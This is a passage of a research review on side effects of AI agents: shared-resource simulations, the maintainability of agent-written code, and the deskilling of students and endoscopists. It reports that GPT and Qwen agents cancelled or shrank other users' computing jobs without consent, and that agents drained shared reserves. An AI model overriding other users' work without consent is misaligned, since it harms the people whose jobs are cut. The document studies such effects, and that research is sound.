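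*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes rules under which five agents privately decide each month how much to take from a shared stock. If the stock falls below five units, nobody can take anything more. The agents may fail because they don't foresee the long-term results, so one version tells them that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

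Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which overuse begins. In their simulation, four copies of one model each manage electricity for someone who both produces and uses it. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so each is 2.75 short and the group is 11 short. An agent can draw on a shared reserve or switch some things off, and the utility grid supplies the rest. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts with 30. Like the fish in the lake, it renews itself fastest when half full. Heavy use reduces its capacity.

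The prompt instructs each agent to keep its own supply running for as long as the run lasts. It includes a note that heavy draws can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents can't communicate or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then varied only the speed of renewal. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

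| Model | Demand 20% below peak renewal | Demand equal to peak renewal | Demand 10% above | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover demand and overdrew it when renewal couldn't. At the higher level of scarcity, they practically emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. The average round at which this happened ranged from 14 to 20 across the models. For every model, more than 93% of the energy the grid had to supply came in the second half of the run, so a 12-round trial would have missed most of the harm. The reserve also ran down when the researchers made renewal faster and raised demand to match, which rules out slow renewal as the explanation.

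The agents could have avoided this with a small sacrifice. At the higher level of scarcity, the reserve renews at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, 1.83 less than the group wants. The agents could close that gap if each gave up about 0.46 kilowatt-hours, less than 5% of a night's demand. An empty reserve doesn't renew, which leaves each agent 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night, six times as much.

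Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked more formally whether sustained use was feasible. They searched for the fixed rule for contributing, saving and drawing that would give the group the best service over time, with each round counting 95% as much as the one before. The best rule kept the reserve at least half full. The reserve also stayed at least half full in a second calculation, in which each agent cared only about its own service. But when each round counted only 90% as much as the last, the self-interested agents drained the reserve, with gaps very close to Grok's (0.356 and 0.582 at the two levels of scarcity). Service ten rounds ahead keeps 60% of its weight at the 95% rate and 35% at the 90% rate.

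The agents overdrew the reserve even though their target covered it indirectly, since their own later supply depended on it. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The overuse looks more like shortsightedness than indifference, although the researchers point out that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve renews and failure to coordinate would all look the same. An agent with no stake in the reserve's future would presumably do no better, but the researchers didn't test one.

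### One agent for each user

Agents that share a resource will often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, to a single coordinator serving all the users. It used up to five recent models in 77 scenarios.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share a night's budget for AI computing that can't cover all their jobs. In another, four programmers want their fixes merged before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all. In a third, a clinic is fully booked, and fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone else's routine appointment. The agents in these teams could message one another. The first two rows of the table show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. The last row shows how often the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and also rebooked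 the other patient.

| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Time for testing code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Taking too much wasn't the main cause of the teams' losses. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked them for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

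GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than those without it, so the group gained overall while some users lost their work.

Better instructions removed much of the loss. The Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. New booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams to 95.3%, also above the coordinator. So giving each user an agent doesn't necessarily make the group's result worse. The coordinator is also a hard baseline to beat, because it receives every user's request. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test groups of people acting for themselves, who might have done better or worse than the teams.

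### Agents that choose alike

Similar agents can waste a resource just by making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. The trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 if everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

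When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes after a sentence was added warning that many drivers would probably see the same message and crowd that road. About 96% of the agents then used the other road, and they were still doing so after 100 days.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching roads. The switch would also have saved the other 49 agents a total of about 69 minutes. Because switching would have helped both the agent and the group, this harm is not an externality in the usual sense. The agents shared a model and a message, so their mistakes didn't average out as independent ones would.

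The loss varied widely with the setup. The same one-sentence warning added only about three minutes for Claude agents and five for Gemini agents. In groups of 20 GPT agents who otherwise received the previous day's travel times, giving the warning to five of them cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65. GPT agents also did badly with no message at all. Nearly all of them switched roads every day, and their trips averaged 96 minutes.

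Groups of 20 people who received the warning averaged 62 minutes, perhaps because some usually followed it and others usually went against it. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged 80. A study of the human drivers alone would have found that the agents made them better off, but anyone who had sent an agent would have been worse off because of its choices.

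In a second study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the group's resource grows, but the agents fail to use it. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds, using two servers. The small server can finish two jobs a round. The large server can finish six, but it is down at first. When it recovers, the status report still lists it as down because the report runs two rounds late.

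Agents first had to discover that the large server could recover. In one test, every job went to the small server for two rounds before the agents could choose. Neither of the two models then tried the large server in any of 1,152 decisions unless the instructions explained that it might recover. In another test, a 69-word explanation cut one model's missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%.

Groups that found the extra capacity didn't always use all of it. In the last round of another test, nine jobs remained, and the two servers could finish eight of them. The agents saw a record showing that the large server had just completed a job. Four of the five models then sent nearly every job there, leaving the small server idle, and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini, favored the small server and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the large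 server, the average would have been 7.4.

This loss isn't depletion, because both servers are as good as ever in the next round. The group loses only the work that the idle server could have done. Suppose n jobs and h rounds remain, and the two servers can finish a and b jobs per round. If every agent chooses the first server, the avoidable loss is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. With six jobs, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Claude Haiku 5.5's results matched this formula exactly, so the same crowding led to a loss of two jobs in one setting and none in another.

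Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine Sol agents received the same number, the average fell to 5.12, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. The numbers had little effect on Haiku or another GPT model.

Whether the shared record helped or harmed depends on what the result is compared with. Seeing the record raised Sol's average from 2.1 jobs to 6.0. The group was still two jobs short of the maximum, but a comparison with the best possible outcome can only show a loss or no effect.

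### When more capable agents do better

In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them and overloaded if too many tried at once. The simplest agents decided by independent coin flips. More sophisticated populations combined different language models and adjusted their behavior after each success or failure. In one version, agents with similar habits formed groups.

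When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it less often than the other populations did. When it could serve more than half, the sophisticated populations almost eliminated overloads. In the version with groups, the agents typically split into two blocs of three and one loner, and the agents in a bloc tended to act together. A bloc of three is enough on its own to overload a resource that serves two, but not one that serves four.

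Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population decides whether sophistication helps. But the ratio at which it starts or stops helping probably depends on the baseline, because the baseline agents, the coin-flippers, have the ratio built in, while the other agents don't know the capacity. If the resource can serve two of seven agents, each coin-flipper tries to use it with a probability of two-sevenths. By the binomial formula, such agents cause an overload 26–36% of the time at every capacity Johnson tested.

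Counting overloads also measures only one kind of failure. In the version with groups, only three or four agents tended to use the resource even when there was room for more. Their apparent success therefore came partly from leaving capacity idle, which would have counted as a loss in the server study.

The language models in Johnson's main experiment were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters. Johnson reports that larger commercial models did worse than small ones in the same game, but results from the other experiments are mixed. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had their agents reason for longer at the higher level of scarcity, Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's didn't clearly change. In the road experiment, reasoning cut the warned GPT agents' average trip from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But Ezaki and colleagues found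 that agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

### How far the setting decides the result

Instructions and group size also matter. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games about shared interests in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Some prompts stressed the player's own interest and others the group's. In one game, if all players hold back, they take half the stock each round and it grows back completely, but if they all take as much as they can, nothing remains after the first round.

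Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the model and instructions of more successful users. Players of this game ended up at 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In the groups of 64, most had switched to selfish instructions. In small groups, cooperative players were sometimes grouped with other cooperative players and did well enough for users to copy them. Larger groups nearly always included some selfish players, who earned more than the cooperative players in the same group.

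So the same models can sustain a resource or ruin it, depending on choices researchers make before the experiment starts. An average over such experiments would mostly reflect those choices. For example, GPT's mean reserve gap over the four levels of demand is 0.13. Eight more tests at the lowest level would have lowered it to about 0.04, and eight more at the highest would have raised it to about 0.31, with no change in how the agents behave.

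The experiments give better evidence about when side effects cause harm. The energy reserve was not harmed until demand exceeded what it could renew, and crowding onto one server had no ill effect when there were fewer jobs or more time. This fits the argument that side effects become harmful when slack runs out.

Several of the largest losses have little to do with what a target leaves out. The agents on the crowded road and server were failing at their own targets, and better coordination would have helped them as well as everyone else. El and Zou's experiment is closer to the question, because the audience's votes didn't depend on whether a message was true and false claims could have either risen or fallen. They mostly rose, but each of the two models had only one round of training per task, so the experiment can't show whether the harm would have kept growing. The reserve experiment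 did track harm over time, as SlopCodeBench does for code, but the researchers had designed its resource to renew more slowly as it ran down.

None of these researchers set out to find helpful side effects. To measure how common they are, researchers would have to pick ordinary tasks at random, give some to agents and some to people, and record improvements outside the task as carefully as damage.

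## Code written by AI agents: experiments and repository records

Software is one of the best places to measure unsteered side effects. Coding agents are seldom rewarded for writing code that is easy to change. Software projects also record the author and date of every change, so researchers can check what happened to an agent's code months later.

*Maintainability* is how easily someone can correct, improve or adapt a program. Code that is quick to write but makes future changes harder carries *technical debt*. For example, an agent may save a minute by copying a function instead of reusing it, but someone may later spend an extra hour fixing the same bug in both copies. This extra work arises only if the code has to change. Researchers can therefore either inspect code for features that tend to cause trouble, or have someone try to change it and see how hard that is.

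### Agents extending their own code

The SlopCodeBench experiment took the first approach. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages, it has to make the tool handle other programming languages, search by the structure of the code and make automatic corrections. At each stage the agent sees only the new instructions and the code it has already written, so it has to build on its earlier design. The instructions did not steer the quality of the code. The standard prompt asked for a program that met the specification and added, "That is all you need to do."

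One of the two quality measures, *structural erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function, which rises by one with each simple branch. Each function gets a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the weight of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the weight of all functions.

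Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 12 × √100 = 120, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines, which have a weight of 2 × √25 = 10 each. Erosion is 120/220, or 55%. If an agent adds a new feature to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 15 and 144 lines, its weight rises to 180 and erosion rises to 180/280, or 64%. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 120/250, or 48%. The measure can therefore show improvement as well as decline.

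The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate code elsewhere in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and found that erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

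Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. The researchers based some of those patterns on agents' known bad habits, which could make agents look worse than people, but the patterns contributed little to the decline over time.

All the models worked on the same problems, so the runs are not independent. But even if only the 36 problems are counted as independent cases, erosion would rise in 28 or more of them by chance only about once in 1,700 experiments. The decline was also similar in models from different companies, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

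Programs might get worse as they grow, no matter who writes them. To check this, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories written mainly by people, sampling up to 30 changes from each repository's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share of cases in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
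| Rise in erosion per stage or sampled change, in percentage points | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Rise in verbosity per stage or sampled change, in percentage points | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The human repositories also declined, but less often and by less. If each were equally likely to improve or decline, a split at least as uneven as the observed 53% to 47% would occur about one time in five. The direction of change in human code is therefore hard to distinguish from random drift, while the agents' code clearly leans towards decline.

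The size of the gap is less certain, because the agents and the people wrote different programs. The agents added major features to new programs, while many of the human repositories were already mature, and new programs may erode quickly whoever writes them. Orlanski and colleagues also dropped problems that didn't test design decisions, so poor design probably causes more trouble in their problems than in ordinary work.

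Erosion also can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely. At 2.6 points per stage, a program at the agents' average of 68% would reach the maximum of 100% after about 12 more stages. The total amount of tangled code could keep growing after that, but no program in this experiment went past eight stages.

### Asking for better code

Three models also worked with a prompt that listed kinds of bloat to avoid. The prompt lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, and the other two models' by 22 or 23 percentage points. The code still generally got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the prompt, though GPT 5.4's improved between the first stage and the last. For the other two models, the prompt gave the code a better starting point but didn't remove its tendency to get worse, so the code would take longer to decline to any given level but would still reach it.

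The prompt against bloat and another that told agents to plan first raised the cost of each stage by an average of 12.1%. With the prompt against bloat, the share of stages in which the code passed every test also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This is some evidence that an agent that puts effort into quality has less left for its target, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes. However, one of the three AI models passed just as many stages with the prompt as without it.

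### Whether later changes become harder

Eroded code is technical debt only if it makes later work harder, and in SlopCodeBench it barely did. A program's erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the agent's test results at the next stage and 0.167 with the cost of that stage. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents' code becomes more complex, but it does little to show that erosion itself causes much harm within a few stages.

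Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, directly measured how hard the code was to change later. They started with 1,377 tasks based on real software projects. For each one, they emptied the functions the task involved and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests without already solving the task. The same agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human original.

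Across four models, there were 454 cases in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. In about 292 of them (64.3%), the successful attempt had started from human code rather than agent code. Agents' performance varies between runs, so some of these disagreements would have happened even with identical starting code. But those should divide about evenly and can't explain an imbalance this large.

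The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when an agent started from code written by an agent instead of code written by a human. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

| Task | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 |
| Adding a feature | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.8 |
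| Refactoring | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 |

GPT-5 did about as well with its own code as with human code, so leaving maintainability out of the target doesn't inevitably cause this harm. The other three models did worse with their own code on every kind of task.

Four standard measures of the first version's complexity and length did not predict which attempt would win. Whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors was a better predictor. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes a default. Both versions pass the existing tests. In the 405 cases with complete data, the odds that the human version would win were 1.83 times as high when there was a difference of this kind. But when the researchers had another AI model examine the failures, it traced only about a fifth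 of them to such a difference.

The design favors human code in three ways. Each project's maintainers had seen the human version when they wrote the final tests, so an agent's version could fail because it did something they didn't expect, even if it was no harder to change. The models may have seen the human code during training. Reviewers had probably already improved the accepted human code, while the agent's version was an unreviewed first draft, so the experiment overstates the harm in projects that review their agents' work carefully.

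Patel and colleagues suspect that the costs would compound over a longer series of changes, but each of their tests ended after one.

### When people extend the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for people to extend. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new developers were randomly assigned AI-assisted or unassisted solutions from the first phase, which they extended without using AI.

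The median time was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the other code. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

The trial is good evidence against a very large harm. It can't rule out a moderate one, since 38 minutes is about 22% of the median time for unassisted code. With only 75 people, it also couldn't detect a consistent shift of one or two percent per task.

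AI seemed to make the results more varied. The median solution added 123 lines with AI and 166 without it. But the average was higher with AI, at 643 lines against 216, because four developers used it to add more than 2,000 lines each. One of them added 10,788. A wide spread around a similar median looks more like drift than accumulation, although the spread comes from only a few people. The study's quality score averages over the code, so longer solutions don't score lower just for their length. The two longest solutions received the two highest scores.

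These developers worked in late 2024, mostly with assistants that completed lines of code or answered questions. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who reads each suggestion before accepting it can reject a confusing one, so the developers at least partly steered the quality of the code.

### Projects that adopted an AI coding tool

Records from real projects cover a longer period. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same main programming language and had similar activity histories.

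Their method compares how much the two groups changed. For example, if warnings grew by 50% in the adopting projects and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30% (1.15 × 1.30 ≈ 1.50). This removes trends that affect both groups, as long as the adopting projects would have changed like the others without Cursor.

Adopting Cursor raised the number of warnings from an automatic code checker by 30.3% and the total complexity of the code by 41.6%. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people using Cursor wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

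Both figures are totals, so they tend to rise whenever a project grows. In a separate analysis that allowed for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Maintainers have about 30% more warnings to deal with than they would without Cursor, but about as many as expected for a project of that size, so which result is more relevant depends on the baseline.

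However, if agents write more lines than a feature needs, the extra code is itself a side effect, and adjusting for project size leaves out part of the harm. This may be happening, since agents' code in SlopCodeBench was much more repetitive than human code. But a project may also be larger because it does more, in which case some of the extra warnings are an ordinary result of having more features.

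He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings or complexity tended to add fewer lines the following month, which suggests a cycle in which technical debt slows a project down. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed, and it rose far less than that. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less.

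The study shows that the harm persisted, but not that it kept growing. Much of the harm could have come from the burst of new code in the first two months, especially if developers then stopped using the tool.

### How long agents' code lasts

Another approach is to measure how soon someone changes or deletes an agent's code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code for at least five months each. Agents and people had added these lines to 215 repositories through accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

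Earlier studies disagreed about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's, so Rahman and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the method. They varied choices such as whether each line or each pull request counts once, and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. They also compared agents with people across all repositories and only within the same repositories. This produced 44 analyses for agents that work under human direction, such as GitHub Copilot, and 44 for Devin, which works more autonomously.

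| Type of agent | Code lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner than human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, mostly Copilot | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The choices hardly affected the direction of the result for supervised agents. Their code tended to last longer than human code, largely because Copilot's did.

Whether Devin's code appeared more or less durable than human code depended on how the lines were weighted. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people changed few of them. When each line counted equally, Devin's lines changed at about 0.90 times the rate of human lines. The ratio was 1.19 when each pull request counted equally and 1.56 when each block of neighboring lines did.

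The largest effect came from how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Lines in one repository often change together, for instance when someone reorganizes a whole file, so they aren't independent cases. An analysis that treated them as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 for the ratio of 0.90. Accounting for this dependence widened the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89. In the comparisons across repositories, the number of analyses in which Devin's code changed significantly sooner fell from 15 of 22 to 3, about as many as randomly shuffling the labels produced.

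Devin's code may still be more or less durable than human code, even though the comparison found no clear difference. Only 31 repositories contained both, so comparisons within repositories could reliably detect only differences of more than about threefold. Results also varied widely between projects. In one, people and agents later changed 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human ones. In another, they changed 73.3% and 1.3%, respectively.

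### What a change to the code means

How long code goes unchanged is a poor measure of whether a side effect was harmful, unless researchers also know why developers changed it. Developers may leave a function alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. They may also change good code to add a feature.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) compared changes to 508 files created by agents with changes to 508 files created by people in the same 100 repositories. During the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files. Over the whole period, bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%.

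This suggests that agents' files contained fewer bugs, but Sawada and colleagues warn against treating low maintenance as proof of quality, since developers may avoid code that is hard to follow. The reasons for changes are also difficult to classify. When Rahman and colleagues used AI models to sort the changes and corrected for the models' errors, fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to each group's code. A simpler keyword method suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, but the AI models and human reviewers found no such difference.

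People did most of the maintenance in both studies, making 83% of the changes to agents' files in Sawada and colleagues' sample and 87.7% of the changes to agents' code in Rahman and colleagues'. Any technical debt in this code therefore falls mainly on human maintainers.

A revert, in which someone undoes a change, is a clearer sign of trouble. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests and looked for reverts within 90 days of acceptance. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people. These rates are estimates, because the method searches later changes to the same file for messages that mention a revert, and some of those messages could refer to a different change.

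There was also a beneficial side effect. Among the pull requests whose code Kraishan could inspect, 2.9% of those by agents contained a pattern associated with security problems, compared with 4.6% of those by people. For example, agents were less likely to write a password directly into the code. Claude Code was an exception, at 9.5%, although its pull requests were also much larger.

Different companies' agents pursue much the same target, usually working code, but can have opposite effects on something that target leaves out. This is a reason to doubt that the target determines the direction of every side effect. However, the agents did different work, which may account for some of the differences. A company that gives Codex small, well-defined jobs and Devin difficult ones would see more reverts for Devin even if both wrote equally good code.

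Kraishan also found that no agent created more follow-up work per line than people did. That measure divides the number of later changes by the size of the original pull request, so it can make an agent that writes too much code look better than it is. If two pull requests each need one repair and one is ten times as long, the longer one appears to need a tenth of the maintenance.

### Why the results differ

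The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Time span | Human control over the AI's code | Period of the AI tools | Result for AI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Complexity and repetition | 3–8 stages | None during the task | 2025–26 | Worse over time |
| Patel and colleagues | Success of an agent's next change | One change | None | 2025–26 | Worse |
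| Borg and colleagues | Time people needed for the next change | One change | A developer worked with the AI | Late 2024 | No clear difference |
| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity of a project | Several months | Varied | 2024–25 | Worse, mostly through growth |
| Rahman and colleagues | Time until a line changed | At least 5 months | Projects accepted the code | 2024–25 | As durable or more so |
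| Sawada and colleagues | Number and type of later changes | 6 months | Projects accepted the code | 2024–25 | Fewer changes |
| Kraishan | Reverts | 90 days | Projects accepted the code | 2024–25 | Depends on the agent |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Inspections of code usually find that AI makes it more complex, while studies of later changes often find no extra burden. Both findings can be right, because complex code can work for months before anyone needs to change it. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, agents' code made the next task harder in ways that the usual measures of complexity missed, so neither kind of evidence is enough alone.

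Human control probably explains another part of the difference. The two experiments in which nobody reviewed the code both found harm, while the three studies of accepted pull requests mostly didn't. Projects often don't accept pull requests from some agents. In Kraishan's data, they accepted 76% of human pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, and Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. The code that lasted so well in Rahman and colleagues' study was therefore what remained after reviewers had rejected or improved much of Copilot's work.

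If this explanation is right, unsteered code tends to get worse, and people can prevent much of the harm by steering it. The agents' work then also takes up reviewers' time, which the later record of the code doesn't include. But the evidence can't confirm this explanation, because the studies with more human control also used older tools and measured different outcomes, and nobody has yet run the same long experiment with and without reviewers.

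Experiments and repository records also have different weaknesses. In an experiment, researchers can give agents and people the same task, but they choose the task and often leave out the colleagues who would normally object to bad code. Repository records include ordinary work and real reviewers, but people decide which jobs to give to agents. If they choose easy ones, agents' code will look better than it would on the jobs people kept for themselves. Evidence that side effects lean in one direction would therefore be more convincing if it came from both kinds of study. Rising code complexity comes closest so far. Orlanski and colleagues found it in experiments, and He and colleagues found it in real projects, although much of the rise there came from the projects getting larger.

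Most of these studies followed code for six months or less, which is a short time for studying accumulation. Models are also replaced so quickly that by the time anyone knows how a model's code aged over two years, few developers will still be using that model. We can't assume that newer models write cleaner code. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion was lower for GPT 5.5 than for GPT 5.2 Codex (49% versus 73%), but slightly higher for Claude Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.5 (76% versus 70%).

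A planned study could help with the missing comparison over time. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published the design of *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but no results yet. They plan to give agents problems that developers solved before 2021, along with the code as it stood before each solution, and compare the agents' solutions with the developers'. They then plan to measure whether technical debt rises faster across successive releases with the agents' changes than with the developers' changes. Unlike SlopCodeBench, the study would compare agents and people on the same work in the same projects.

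Coppola and colleagues expect agents to create debt faster, but their statistical tests could also show the opposite. Each agent will start from code that people wrote, so the study may miss much of the harm if it comes from agents building on their own earlier shortcuts, as in SlopCodeBench.

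## Systems in use: effects on skills, public debate and shared services

Unlike code, which stays the same until somebody edits it, people change while they use an AI system. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths in the bowel may get worse at spotting them alone, or may learn from what the software points out. A system that chooses posts for millions of readers may change how they see their political opponents. A program that collects text from the web may slow the sites it visits. Developers rarely include any of these effects in a system's target.

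### Skills

When a student asks a chatbot for help with a math problem, the target is a solved problem, and the effect on what the student can later do without the chatbot is a side effect. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a third without AI.

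GPT Base raised students' practice grades by 48%, and GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers, raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor users did about as well as students who had practiced alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

GPT Tutor improved practice results more than GPT Base while doing much less damage to learning, so better practice results don't have to come at the expense of learning. But GPT Tutor's designers were trying to protect learning, so they steered this side effect. The unsteered version, GPT Base, did harm. The exam could also have revealed a benefit, but GPT Tutor's users, whose practice grades had more than doubled, learned no more than students working alone.

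Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Four sessions are too few to tell whether the loss would grow over a school year or whether students would notice it and change their habits. The education policy organization FutureEd says a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

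Experienced professionals could lose skills too. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

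Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. The endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 examinations in total. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer, in the Polish study, or any polyp of at least 5 millimeters, in the Norwegian one.

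| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centers, and only four endoscopists improved. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention when it was off.

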